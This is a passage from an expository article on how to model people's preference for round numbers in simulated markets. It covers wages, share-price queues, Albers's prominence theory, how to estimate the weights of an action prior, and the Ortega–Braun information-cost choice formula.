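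Employers' own rounding therefore explains these wages better than workers' bias does. This result does not apply to shop prices, where there is good evidence that customers have the bias. In a simulated shop, the bias belongs in the customers' decisions, and sellers that maximise profit may then choose prices such as $6.99 without a prior of their own.

### When rounding is reasonable

An employer rarely knows exactly how much a new employee will contribute, but this uncertainty alone does not make a round salary of 3,000 reais a better choice than a calculated 2,967. A producer who thinks its rival will make about 24 units has a best reply of (60 − 24)/2 = 18. If it thinks that 14 and 34 units are equally likely, the average is still 24. Each extra unit the rival makes changes the producer's profit by the same amount, so only the average matters and the best choice is still 18. Rounding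 to 20 reduces its expected profit by 0.04·2² = 0.16 cents, just as it would if the producer were certain.

Rounding is reasonable when finding the exact answer takes more effort than it is worth. A producer that rounds its best reply to the nearest multiple of 5 is off by at most 2.5 units and loses at most 0.25 cents. But a producer that expects its rival to make 20 would round to 20, and making 25 instead would cost it a full cent. It would round to 25 only if it expected the rival to make 15 or less. Experimenters can therefore test whether rounding explains the clustering by asking producers, before they choose, what they expect their rival to make. If people who expect 20 often make 25, rounding is not enough to explain it.

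Reyes includes the cost of effort in a model of wages. Each firm starts with a round estimate of the best salary and pays to learn the exact figure only if it expects the gain in profit to exceed the cost. Firms that find the calculation easier should therefore round less. When he grouped firms by size, the results fit this prediction closely, with a correlation of −0.97 between size and the share of salaries that he attributes to rounding. But as individual firms grew, they became only slightly less likely to pay round salaries, with a correlation of −0.01. The second comparison is a fairer test because large firms may differ from small ones in many ways besides the cost of working out a salary, and it supports the theory much less strongly.

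Dube and colleagues instead treat a round wage as something for which an employer will sacrifice profit. They write δ for the share of profit it would give up, and η for the percentage increase in workers that a firm gets by raising pay 1%. If the most profitable wage differs from the round one by a proportion ω, the employer pays the round wage when

ω²/2 ≤ δ/(η(1 + η)).

The loss grows with the square of the gap, as it does for the producers. It also grows with η, because a firm that pays too little loses more workers when they respond strongly to wages. In the payroll records, the peak at $10.00 drew in wages from up to 8% away. In Oregon, η was between 2 and 3, which makes δ about 2% to 4% of profit. On Mechanical Turk, where pay had much less effect on whether people accepted a task, a δ of 0.3% was enough to explain an even wider spread.

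These two models can fit the same wages, but they predict different responses if a consultant tells the employer the exact best wage for free. In Reyes's model, the employer would pay that wage. If δ reflects a real liking for round wages, or the convenience of administering them, the employer would still pay $10.00. Neither study tested this. Dube and colleagues also allow that δ may represent managers' mental effort, in which case free advice would reduce δ.

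Some rounding happens only when people report a number. Someone paid 1,987 reais may truthfully tell an interviewer that they earn about 2,000, and if they don't remember the exact amount, the round figure fairly reflects how much they know. In Brazil's 2010 census, where people reported their own pay, 96.1% of monthly earnings were multiples of 10, compared with 29.5% in employers' records. The comparison is inexact because the census included informal workers, whose employers may round more. Dube and colleagues made a closer comparison for the three American states, where the excess at $10.00 was 4.3% of workers in a household survey but 1.0% in payroll records. When they corrected the survey using a 1977 study that had also asked employers, the excess fell to 1.4%. At least two-thirds of the survey's peak therefore came from how people answered.

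A designer who tried to match the survey by giving employers a strong preference for $10.00 would put far too many people on that wage. It would be better to simulate the exact wages and then round what the simulated workers report.

### Longer queues at round prices

Share prices raise a further problem, because no single person chooses them. Osborne found that they were concentrated at whole dollars, and researchers have often taken such clustering as evidence that round prices are barriers that the market is slow to cross. A simpler possible explanation is that limit orders to buy at the same price wait in a queue, and the best buying price falls only when that queue runs out. If investors like to place orders at $30.00, the queue there will be longer and take longer to clear. The price could then stay at $30.00 for longer even if nobody behaved differently once it got there.

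Jung and Lee (2026), in *Do Round Numbers Hold Prices?*, tested this with every change in the best prices of five shares on Nasdaq in 2025: Apple, Cisco, Intel, SoFi and American Airlines. Each time the price reached a new level, they recorded how many shares were waiting to be bought and sold there and how long the price stayed. They could then compare round and ordinary prices with equally long queues.

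They first tested the method on simulated markets where they knew the correct answer. At one price they made the queues longer and changed nothing else, and the price stayed there 2.33 times as long as elsewhere. Adjusting for queue length brought the ratio down to the correct value of 1.00. A cruder adjustment, which assumed a simple relationship between queue length and time, gave 0.90 and would have led them to infer an effect that did not exist.

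In the real data, queues were longer at whole dollars for all five shares, by 7% to 12% for Cisco and almost 50% for Intel and SoFi. Yet even before any adjustment, the median time prices stayed at whole dollars was shorter than elsewhere for every share. After the adjustment, stays at whole dollars were 6% to 7% shorter than elsewhere for Intel and SoFi, and were not reliably longer for any of the five. These shares therefore show no extra delay at whole dollars for either queues or barriers to explain.

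Jung and Lee did find something like a weak barrier in the direction of price changes. When a whole dollar was the best buying price for Intel, 54% of one-cent moves were upward, away from the round number. When it was the best selling price, only 46% were upward, so most moves were again away from it. Part of this difference remained after they allowed for queue length, and SoFi showed a similar pattern. Apple and Cisco did not, and there were too few observations of American Airlines to tell. Some of Intel's results for the length of stays also depended on how they adjusted for distance from the nearest whole dollar. They call all these comparisons descriptive, partly because traders choose where to queue based on how they expect the price to move.

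The study also shows how much the choice of data matters. A whole dollar was Intel's best buying price in 15,800 of 1.64 million stays, just under the 1% that an even spread over the hundred cent endings would give. Counting only these prices would hide the strong preference for round numbers that appears in the queues. Bloomfield and colleagues, who counted customers' transactions, did find a large excess at whole dollars. To estimate a preference, a designer should therefore use the numbers that people themselves choose, such as the prices on their limit orders, and let the simulated exchange produce the market price.

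### Choosing between a prior, a payoff term and rounded reports

With a single set of payoffs, an action prior and a payoff term (a bonus for choosing a round number) can fit the same choices equally well, but they lead to different choices when conditions change. As the effort of processing information falls to zero, an agent with an action prior chooses whatever earns most, while an agent with a payoff term still gives up some profit for a round number. The most useful checks therefore change the conditions or compare two kinds of data.

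| Check | Result | Modelling choice |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what people report with exact records | Only the reports cluster | Leave the agents' choices alone and round the reported data |
| Change the market so that the benchmarks are not round | Peaks stay at the same round numbers | Action prior or payoff term |
| | Peaks move with the benchmarks | Neither; model cooperation or competition directly |
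| Give people the exact best choice, or more time to find it | Clustering largely disappears | Action prior |
| | Clustering remains, at a cost to the chooser | Payoff term |
| See how buyers or workers respond to round numbers | They treat them differently from nearby numbers | Put the response in their decisions, so that it changes the chooser's payoff |

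## Choosing the prominent numbers and their weights

A designer who chooses an action prior must still decide which numbers to favour and by how much. Evans and Ganesh favoured every multiple of 5, a wider set than Converse and Dennis's prominent numbers. Under an older theory, roundness is a matter of degree, which makes it possible to reconcile the two sets.

### Building numbers from 1, 2 and 5

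Albers (1997), in *Foundations of a theory of prominence in the decimal system*, a series of working papers from Bielefeld University, proposes that people build a numerical answer in stages from full-step numbers. These are 1, 2 or 5 times a power of ten: 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and so on. Converse and Dennis later called these numbers prominent. To reach any other number, people add and subtract full-step numbers, using each at most once. For example, 42 is 50 − 10 + 2.

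In the fifth paper of the series, Albers (1998) describes going from 100 up to 200, 500 and 1,000, or down to 50, 20 and 10, as repeated doubling or halving. This is approximate, since 500 is two and a half times 200, but the steps do grow roughly in proportion to the numbers. Albers also compares the perception of numbers with the Weber–Fechner law, which holds that relative differences matter more than absolute ones when people perceive brightness, loudness and weight. A difference of 2 units is 20% of 10 but only 2% of 100, so someone choosing between 100 and 102 has less reason to bother with it than someone choosing between 10 and 12.

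Albers and Guentzel (1998), in *The Boundedly Rational Decision Process Creating Probability Responses*, tested whether people construct answers this way. They asked 30 people questions that called for a number, then asked how they had arrived at each answer and which other numbers they had considered. They analysed only the 134 reports that concerned probabilities and in which people remembered more than their final answer.

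In these reports, people first chose 0, 50 or 100 as an anchor. They adjusted it by one full-step number, trying different ones until they could not improve the result. Then they made smaller and smaller adjustments until they could not judge any finer. Someone who ends at 42% might start at 50, try 50 − 20 = 30, find that too low, settle on 50 − 10 = 40, and add 2. Someone with a vaguer idea would stop at 40 or stay at 50.

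Albers and Guentzel's detailed model of this process describes 127 of the 134 reports reasonably well. Several limitations weaken this support. People may tidy up their reasoning when they recall it, and the analysis left out anyone who jumped straight to an answer, because they had no intermediate numbers to report. The model also seems to come from the same interviews that it describes. Producers in the quantity game have no scale with ready-made anchors at 0, 50 and 100, so they may start from 20, 10 or the quantity they made last time.

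### How fine a step people use

Albers measures roundness by exactness, the size of the finest step a person uses to reach a number. If a number can be built in several ways, Albers uses the one whose finest step is largest. The term is a little confusing because a larger exactness means a rougher answer.

| Quantity | How to build it | Finest step | Full-step number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
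| 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 30 | 20 + 10 | 10 | No |
| 15 | 10 + 5 | 5 | No |
| 25 | 20 + 5 | 5 | No |
| 22 | 20 + 2 | 2 | No |
| 21 | 20 + 1 | 1 | No |

(30 is also 50 − 20, which would make its finest step 20, but a producer who can make at most 32 units has little reason to think of 50.)

On this scale, 15 and 25 are less round than 10 and 20 but rounder than 22. A prior that favours all multiples of 5 equally gives 15 the same weight as 20. The scale also divides the numbers that aren't multiples of 5 into two groups. Those ending in 2, 3, 7 or 8 are two away from a multiple of 5, so people can reach them with a finest step of 2, while those ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 need a step of 1. A step of 5 is a third of 15 but a fifth of 25, so if people work to a constant relative exactness, as Albers proposes, slightly more of them should choose 15 than 25.

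In the second paper of the series, Albers, Albers and colleagues (1997) propose a rule for predicting which step a person will use. People with vague information often cannot attach probabilities to the possible answers, but they can name the highest and lowest answers that seem reasonable. According to the rule, they choose a step that leaves three to five candidates in that range, including any rounder numbers. The researchers report support from retail prices, estimates of town populations and an experiment with different degrees of vagueness. *Zur Prominenzstruktur von Zahlenangaben bei diffuser numerischer Information*, by Vogt and Albers, describes an earlier experiment of that kind, in which people judged by eye where a mark lay on a scale at various distances.

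For the producers, the rule gives different candidates depending on how much they have already worked out.

| Outputs that seem reasonable | Candidates with a step of 10 or more | 5 or more | 2 or more | 1 or more | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 32 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 10, 20, 30, or all five multiples of 5 |
| 15 to 25 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15, 20, 25 |
| 18 to 22 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 18, 20, 22, or all five numbers |

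Evans and Ganesh's list therefore suits producers who have only a vague idea of how much to make, but not those who have nearly solved the problem and should be choosing between numbers like 18 and 20. The rule also fits Converse and Dennis's finding that clustering increases with the range of plausible values. But the rule doesn't justify weighting the five multiples of 5 equally. Producers who use a step of 10 choose only 10, 20 or 30, while those who use a step of 5 may choose any of the five, so 15 and 25 should get less weight.

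### How strongly a round number attracts

Albers's theory ranks numbers by roundness but does not give them weights. Guo and Stewart, in *On the prominence of number*, estimate weights from individuals' purchases through a stockbroker. Customers could enter any whole number of shares, and their entries clustered at numbers such as 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. The data show the numbers customers typed, even though one order may go through as several trades.

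Guo and Stewart suppose that an investor starts with a desired quantity, which can be any number and depends on things like wealth and recent price movements. Each prominent number then pulls on that quantity. The pull follows a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal distances stand for equal ratios. Guo and Stewart multiply each curve by a weight for how prominent the number is. If *x* is the desired quantity, *f*ₖ(*x*) the height at *x* of the curve for the prominent number *k*, and *v*ₖ the weight of that number, then

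probability of choosing *k* = *v*ₖ·*f*ₖ(*x*) / (sum of *v*ⱼ·*f*ⱼ(*x*) over all prominent numbers *j*).

In Guo and Stewart's example, an investor who wants 55 shares buys 50 with probability 0.95, 60 with probability about 0.04 and 70 with probability about 0.01. Since 55 is halfway between 50 and 60, distance cannot explain why the investor is more likely to buy 50 than 60. If the curves for 50 and 60 are equally wide, 50 must have more than twenty times the weight of 60. Guo and Stewart count 60 and 70 as prominent, but much less so than 10, 50 and 100.

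Researchers cannot observe the quantity an investor originally wanted, so Guo and Stewart predict it from economic fundamentals and then fit the curves to what people bought. When the prediction is wrong, an investor who wanted exactly 50 shares can look like one who wanted 70 but was drawn to 50, so 50 may seem to attract choices from further away than it does.

The weight *v* also differs from the prominence weight *w* for the same number. In this model, a prominent number has little pull on desired quantities far from it, because its curve is low there. In an action prior, *w* raises the probability of 20 by the same factor whatever quantity the agent wants, and the payoffs determine whether 20 is close enough to be worth choosing.

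### The units people see

On 20 June 2014 Watchstone Group replaced every 15 of its shares with one worth 15 times as much. Guo and Stewart show that before this reverse split, purchases of exactly 10,000 shares were extremely common. Spending the same amount afterwards required 667 shares, but purchases now peaked at 500 and 1,000. If the company's total value was unchanged, 500 new shares cost 25% less than 10,000 old ones, and 1,000 cost 50% more.

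The buyers before and after the split may have been different people with different budgets. But if investors had favoured a particular stake in the company, the peak should have moved to 667, or to 700 if they had rounded to the nearest hundred. They seem to have favoured the numeral itself, whatever it was worth.

A designer should therefore set the prior in the units that people see when they choose. Suppose the experimenters had counted the producers' output in half-units, so that the range ran from 16 to 64. A producer would then enter 40 to make 20 units and 50 to make 25. Only 50 is a prominent number, so the prior should now favour 25 units over 20, even though the profit from each output would be unchanged.

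Designers often rescale quantities inside the program to run from 0 to 1, which turns outputs of 15, 20 and 25 into about 0.29, 0.5 and 0.71. The extra weight belongs at these rescaled values, not at rounder-looking ones such as 0.3 and 0.7.

### Measures of roundness

The simplest measure of roundness is the number of trailing zeros, which Kim and Hansen used for bitcoin trades. By that measure 10, 20 and 30 are equally round, and 15 is no rounder than 17. Counting all multiples of 5 as round includes 15 and 25, but makes them as round as 20.

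*One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, turns the count of multiples of 5 into an index. If *p* is the share of choices divisible by 5, the index is

*b* = (*p* − 0.20)/0.80.

One whole number in five is divisible by 5, so the index *b* is 0 when choices are evenly spread and 1 when every choice is a multiple of 5. It falls below 0, to a minimum of −0.25, when people avoid multiples of 5, as they might when trying to seem random. If some people choose only multiples of 5 and everyone else spreads their choices evenly, *b* is the proportion of people in the first group.

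It can miss a strong preference for just a few of those multiples. For the share prices that Bloomfield and colleagues studied, *b* is less than 0.02, although trades at whole-dollar prices were more than three times as common as expected.

A study of how language models choose numbers, *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), avoids this problem by separating multiples of 10 from other multiples of 5. For each group, it divides the observed share of choices by the share expected from an even spread. It leaves out the two ends of the range, which may attract or repel choices for reasons unrelated to roundness. For the producers, this would mean leaving out 8 and 32, then comparing the share of choices at 10, 20 and 30 with an expected 13%, and the share at 15 and 25 with an expected share of just under 9%.

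### From a share of choices to a weight

An action prior needs a value of *w*, and a designer can calculate one from *p* when payoffs do not matter, so that people's choices simply follow the prior. Among the 25 quantities from 8 to 32, five are multiples of 5 and twenty are not. If each ordinary quantity has probability *x*, each multiple of 5 has probability *wx*, and 5*wx* + 20*x* = 1. The share of choices at multiples of 5 is then

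*p* = 5*wx* = *w*/(*w* + 4), so *w* = 4*p*/(1 − *p*).

If half of all choices are multiples of 5, *w* is 4 and *b* is 0.375.

| Share at multiples of 5 (*p*) | Index (*b*) | Weight (*w*) | Probability of each multiple of 5 | Probability of each other quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 30% | 0.125 | 1.7 | 6% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 4 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 70% | 0.625 | 9.3 | 14% | 1.5% |
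| 90% | 0.875 | 36 | 18% | 0.5% |

The weight *w* rises steeply as *p* approaches 100%, so a small error in a high *p* changes *w* a lot. Even when *p* is near 50%, *w* is uncertain. If half of 100 independent choices are multiples of 5, the usual 95% margin of error on *p* is about ten percentage points either way, which allows any *w* from about 2.7 to 6. The true margin is wider if a few people made many choices each.

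On a different range, the factor of 4 changes. With *N* possible numbers, of which *m* are prominent,

*w* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(*N* − *m*)/*m*].

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, provide human data for this kind of calculation, although they were studying how people reason about probability. They asked 83 people to rate, in whole numbers from 0 to 100, how likely various kinds of weather were in Ireland, such as "cloudy and cold". People rounded about 55% of their answers to a multiple of 5, as they did in a second experiment with 66 people. The scale has 101 numbers, 21 of them multiples of 5, so *w* is about 4.7.

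This is only a rough guide to the producers. Some people may have answered 0, 50 or 100 because they felt certain or had no idea, which would make *w* too high as a measure of roundness alone. Others may have first leaned toward 40 but given a precise figure they had in mind, such as 42, which would make *w* too low. The Irish respondents could also choose from ten nonzero multiples of 10, while the producers have only three.

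### Different weights for 15 and 20

One value of *w* for all multiples of 5 treats 15 and 20 alike. A designer can separate them with a method that statisticians use to study smoking. People's reports of how many cigarettes they smoke a day tend to cluster at round numbers. *Truth and memory* (2013) treats each answer as either exact or rounded to the nearest 5, 10 or 20, and estimates how often each happens. *Coarsened data in small area estimation* (2026) uses a similar model without the rounding to 20. In that model, a reported 3 must be exact, while a reported 10 may be exact or rounded to the nearest 5 or 10.

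Suppose that people's original numbers are evenly spread, and that half of people answer exactly, 30% round to the nearest 5 and 20% round to the nearest 10. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include one multiple of 10, one other multiple of 5 and eight ordinary numbers. Exact answers put 5% of all answers on each of the ten. Rounding to the nearest 5 adds 15% to each of the two multiples of 5, and rounding to the nearest 10 adds another 20% to the multiple of 10. The multiple of 10 ends up with 40%, the other multiple of 5 with 20% and each ordinary number with 5%, so the weights are 8, 4 and 1.

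In the producers' prior, those weights would give 10, 20 and 30 about 15% each, 15 and 25 about 8% each, and every other quantity about 2%. The same people would have *p* = 60%, and a designer who used only that figure would set *w* at 6 and give the five multiples of 5 a probability of 12% each. The single weight would make 15 and 25 about 50% more likely than they should be.

The smoking models are a limited guide to action, because rounding a reported cigarette count doesn't change how much the person smoked, whereas a producer who rounds changes its output and profit. Rounding to multiples of 5, 10 and 20 also doesn't reproduce Albers's full order, because 40 is a multiple of 20 and 50 is not. But *Truth and memory* includes differences in how inclined people are to round, which many simulations could use. A value of *b* around 0.4 could mean that everyone leans moderately toward multiples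 of 5, or that two in five people use only those numbers. Both populations produce the same overall peaks, so the designer needs several choices from each person to tell them apart.

### Why the weights need their own data

Evans and Ganesh's simulation captured all the peaks in the two-producer market once its prior favoured multiples of 5. They used uniform priors in their accuracy comparison instead, because they had added the preference after seeing the data. They warn that setting a prior this way can leak information into the test.

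Their comparison repeatedly splits the data in half, calibrates the simulation on one half and tests it on the other. This protects against fitting the quirks of one half, but it would not have solved this problem, because the peaks at 15 and 25 are likely to appear in both halves and a designer who has seen the whole chart already knows where they are.

A prior also gives the modeller a lot of freedom. There are more than 33 million ways to choose a set of favoured numbers from 25 quantities, and almost any set of peaks will match some of them. With a separate weight for each quantity and a high enough processing cost, a simulation could copy the overall distribution of choices almost exactly while its agents ignored profit. Costello and Watts cite critics who make a similar complaint about Bayesian models in psychology, that their adjustable priors let them "account for almost any pattern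 of results".

Weights fitted to the producers' own choices could also reflect motives other than a liking for certain numbers. If producers chose 15 because they hoped to share the joint profit, fitting would still raise the weight on 15, and the simulation would keep predicting 15 after the market grew.

A better source for the weights would be a task in which roundness is the only systematic reason to favour a number. For example, students could estimate the number of dots in briefly shown pictures, with the true numbers spread evenly from 8 to 32 and the same reward for accuracy throughout. The designer could fix the weights from their answers before looking at the market data. If the producers then chose 15 more often than the simulation predicted, cooperation would be a plausible reason.

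Weights from a dot-counting task may still not transfer perfectly to other tasks. Albers argues that the smallest step people perceive in sums of money depends on the task, so the same person may count single units when estimating dots and think only in fives when deciding on output. Running the simulation with several values of *w* above and below the estimate would show whether its conclusions depend on the exact weight.

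## Combining the prior with payoffs

After a designer sets the prior's weights, the simulation still needs a rule for trading them off against profit. Suppose that one of two producers expects its rival to make 16 units. Its best reply is (60 − 16)/2 = 22, which earns 19.36 cents. Making 20, a rounder number, earns 19.20 cents, or 0.16 cents less. The rule must determine how often the producer chooses 20 if its prior makes each multiple of 5 four times as likely as any other number.

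The usual answer comes from Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*. In their model, a decision-maker with action prior ρ and processing cost λ chooses the probabilities π that maximise

expected payoff − λ × (divergence of π from ρ).

### The cost of leaving the prior

The divergence in this rule is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

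*D*(π‖ρ) = sum over all actions of π(*a*)·ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when π and ρ are the same and positive otherwise. With *w* = 4, the prior probabilities of 20 and 22 are 10% and 2.5%. A producer that always made 20 would have a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or 2.30. One that always made 22 would have a divergence of ln(1/0.025), or 3.69. If λ is 0.72 cents, the penalties are 1.66 and 2.66 cents.

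Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from a few assumptions about effort. Reaching a less likely option takes more effort, and narrowing the options in two steps takes the same total effort as doing it in one. Someone who narrows 25 equally likely quantities to a group of five, and then to a single quantity, takes two steps, each with probability 1/5. The probabilities multiply to 1/25, but the efforts must add, and only a logarithm turns products into sums. The effort is λ·ln 5 for each step and λ·ln 25 for the two together.

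Human effort may not obey these assumptions. Ortega (2026), in *Bounded-Rationality, Hedging, and Generalization*, treats the Kullback-Leibler divergence as one member of a family and shows that other members lead to different choices from the same payoffs. With the Pearson divergence, for example, π(*a*)/ρ(*a*) rises linearly with the payoff instead of exponentially, so an agent can give poor options zero probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also doesn't depend on how far apart two numbers are, unlike penalties based on transport distance. Shifting probability from 22 to 23 carries the same penalty as shifting it from 22 to 32.

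### Deriving the choice probabilities

Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, find the best probabilities with a Lagrange multiplier, a device for maximising something subject to a condition. The condition here is that the probabilities add up to 1. Write *U*(*a*) for the payoff of action *a* and ν for the multiplier. The quantity to maximise is then

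*L* = Σ π(*a*)·*U*(*a*) − λ·Σ π(*a*)·ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) − ν·(Σ π(*a*) − 1).

At the maximum, a tiny change in any one π(*a*) leaves *L* unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) is zero:

*U*(*a*) − λ·ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) − λ − ν = 0.

Rearranging gives ln(π(*a*)/ρ(*a*)) = *U*(*a*)/λ − (λ + ν)/λ. The last term is the same for every action, so it only rescales the probabilities. Taking exponentials and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

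π(*a*) = ρ(*a*)·exp(*U*(*a*)/λ)/*Z*, where *Z* = Σ ρ(*b*)·exp(*U*(*b*)/λ) over all actions *b*.

In short, π(*a*) ∝ ρ(*a*)·exp(*U*(*a*)/λ). The agent multiplies each prior probability by a factor that grows with the payoff.

Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, shows that the objective has a single peak, so the solution found by setting the derivative to zero is the only maximum. Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, reach the same formula without calculus. They rewrite the objective as a constant minus λ times the divergence of π from the formula's probabilities. A divergence is never negative, so the agent does best by making it zero.

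Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes *Z* and leaves the odds:

π(*a*)/π(*b*) = [ρ(*a*)/ρ(*b*)]·exp((*U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*))/λ).

The odds of the producer making 20 rather than 22 are 4·exp(−0.16/0.72), or about 3.2 to 1. Across all 25 quantities, it makes 20 about 27% of the time, 25 about 20% of the time and 22, its best reply, only 8% of the time. The following table compares this mixture with simpler policies when the rival makes 16.

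| Policy | Average profit (cents) | Penalty (cents) | Profit less penalty (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make 22 | 19.4 | 2.7 | 16.7 |
| Always make 20 | 19.2 | 1.7 | 17.5 |
| Follow the prior exactly | 17.2 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Follow the formula | 19.0 | 0.5 | 18.5 |

Some modellers, including Evans and Ganesh, cap the divergence instead of penalising it. Bhandari shows that the two approaches are equivalent, because every binding cap corresponds to some λ, but the equivalence holds only for a given set of payoffs. If all profits double, an agent with a fixed λ moves further from its prior, while an agent with a fixed cap makes the same choices as before. A designer who plans to vary the payoffs therefore has to decide whether to hold λ or the cap constant.

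### From habit to the best reply

If the prior is uniform, every ρ(*a*) is the same and cancels out, which leaves

π(*a*) = exp(*U*(*a*)/λ) / Σ exp(*U*(*b*)/λ).

This is logit choice, a standard economic model of people who usually but not always pick the better option. In the quantity game, missing the best reply by *d* units costs 0.04·*d*² cents, so each probability is proportional to exp(−0.04·*d*²/λ). This gives a bell curve around the best reply, and its standard deviation, the spread σ, satisfies λ = 0.08·σ². A processing cost of 0.72 cents therefore corresponds to a spread of 3 units. The spread is often easier to judge than λ, because a designer can compare it with how widely people's choices vary.

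As λ approaches zero, even small payoff differences become decisive and the agent always makes its best reply. The prior still matters if two actions tie. Against a rival that produces 11, outputs of 24 and 25 earn the same, so a producer with *w* = 4 chooses 25 four times as often as 24, however small λ is.

As λ grows without limit, *U*(*a*)/λ approaches zero for every action and exp(*U*(*a*)/λ) approaches 1, so the agent's choice probabilities approach its prior. An action with a prior probability of zero stays at zero for any positive λ, however large its payoff. Designers who want to model a strong preference for round numbers should therefore give the other numbers a small but nonzero prior probability.

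Under the odds formula, adding ordinary numbers to the options lowers the share of choices at round numbers unless *w* is raised. Suppose producers can also choose half-units, so that there are 49 possible outputs instead of 25. If *w* stays at 4, the share of choices at the five multiples of 5 under the prior falls from 50% to 31%. Economists illustrate this problem with a traveller who is equally likely to take a car or a blue bus. When a red bus becomes available, logit choice gives each of the three a probability of a third, so the car's share falls even though the two buses differ only in colour. Evans and Prokopenko suggest that a prior can avoid this, but it does so only if the designer resets it, for example by splitting the blue bus's weight between the two buses or by raising *w* when the half-units are added.

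### A prior for action or a bonus for roundness

With a single λ, a payoff bonus for prominent numbers can produce exactly the same choices as a prior. Evans and Prokopenko rewrite the formula so that the prior appears as an addition to the payoff:

ρ(*a*)·exp(*U*(*a*)/λ) = exp((*U*(*a*) + λ·ln ρ(*a*))/λ).

A prominence weight of *w* therefore has the same effect as a bonus of λ·ln *w*. With *w* = 4 and λ = 0.72 cents, the bonus is 0.72 × 1.39, or 1.0 cent, which is also the difference between the penalties for always making 20 and always making 22. No amount of data from producers with this λ could show which model is right.

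The models' predictions differ when λ changes. If two numbers earn the same profit, the prior makes the prominent one *w* times as likely as the other at every λ, while the bonus makes it exp(bonus/λ) times as likely, a ratio that falls toward 1 as λ rises. In the table, the same producer faces a rival that makes 16, and either *w* is fixed at 4 or the bonus is fixed at 1.0 cent.

| λ in cents (spread in units) | Odds of 20 against 22, prior | Odds of 20 against 22, bonus | Share at multiples of 5, prior | Share at multiples of 5, bonus |
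|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (1) | 0.5 | 35,000 | 20% | Almost 100% |
| 0.32 (2) | 2.4 | 13.7 | 48% | 84% |
| 0.72 (3) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.88 (6) | 3.8 | 1.3 | 50% | 26% |

Careful thought therefore makes round choices more common if the preference is modelled as a bonus, and less common if it is modelled as a prior. Converse and Dennis found that hurried and distracted people rely more on prominent numbers, which favours the prior if strain raises λ. A more complicated bonus could also explain this result, for instance if round numbers save effort and people value that saving more when rushed.

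With the prior, nearly all of the increase happens at low values of λ, so a test that adds time pressure would reveal little if people were already following their habits. A good test also needs a best reply that is not round. If the rival made 20, careful producers would make 20 too, and rushing them could reduce the share of round choices even if they had a round-number prior.

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the formula directly, although not with round numbers. They recruited 30 people on Mechanical Turk to solve visual puzzles by setting three circles to black or white. Only one of the eight possible answers to each puzzle was right, and some answers were right more often than others. People practised with ten seconds per puzzle, then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which. Ortega and Stocker used how often people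 chose each answer overall as the prior, and the less time people had, the closer their choices came to it.

Ortega and Stocker also fitted a logit model without a prior. Both models could assign any payoff to any answer in each puzzle, so the logit model could already include a fixed bonus for a favourite answer. The model with the prior still fitted better, with an average error of 0.035 bits compared with 0.050. This is evidence that a habit gains influence under time pressure, an effect that a fixed bonus does not reproduce. The evidence is limited because Ortega and Stocker calculated the prior from the same choices that the model then had to fit. The habit also came from recent practice at the puzzles, and a lifelong habit of using round numbers might respond differently to time pressure.

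Raising the stakes instead of adding time pressure would not by itself separate the models. If every profit is ten times larger, making 20 instead of 22 costs 1.6 cents. With the prior, the odds of 20 against 22 fall to 4·exp(−1.6/0.72), or about 0.43. With a bonus of 1.0 cent, they are exp((1.0 − 1.6)/0.72), which is also about 0.43. As long as λ and the bonus stay fixed, the bonus produces the same odds as a weight of 4 at any level of profit. Higher stakes would help only if they made people think harder, which would lower λ, or if the bonus grew in proportion to profit. The bonus is proportional in Dube and colleagues' model of wages, where employers give up a share of profit for a round wage.

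The same difficulty arises beyond round numbers. In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) study what researchers can infer from people's choices when learning about the options takes effort. They find that researchers can infer very little without assumptions about the model and suitable variation between choice situations. With enough variation, researchers can recover parts of the payoffs and information costs even if they don't know people's priors. The priors are harder to recover when people differ in ways researchers cannot observe. For a simulation of producers, this is a reason to collect several choices from the same people under different time limits.

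### Why the prior has to be an assumption

The formula closely resembles one from the theory of rational inattention, in which people don't know their payoffs and decide how much to find out. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, show that such a person also makes logit choices with an extra weight on each action. In their model, the weights depend on the person's beliefs about the payoffs before investigating and on the cost of information, rather than being habits that the modeller supplies.

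If the person has no reason to expect one action to pay more than another, all the weights are equal and the model reduces to ordinary logit choice. A rationally inattentive producer would therefore favour 20 only if it expected 20 to be profitable unusually often, not just because 20 is round. Evans and Prokopenko describe rational inattention as equivalent to choosing the best possible prior in Ortega and Braun's model. Someone who uses round numbers out of habit has not chosen their prior this way, so Ortega and Braun's fixed prior fits better. The designer must then justify that prior with evidence from outside the model.

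### Training a population of agents

With 25 possible outputs and a known rival, a computer can apply the formula directly. In a larger market, agents may face many situations and rivals with unknown habits. Evans and Ganesh handle such cases with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at the same time. Each agent has a policy that assigns a probability to every action in a given situation. After each choice, the agent receives a reward equal to its profit minus a penalty for departing from the prior, and the training program adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded actions more likely.

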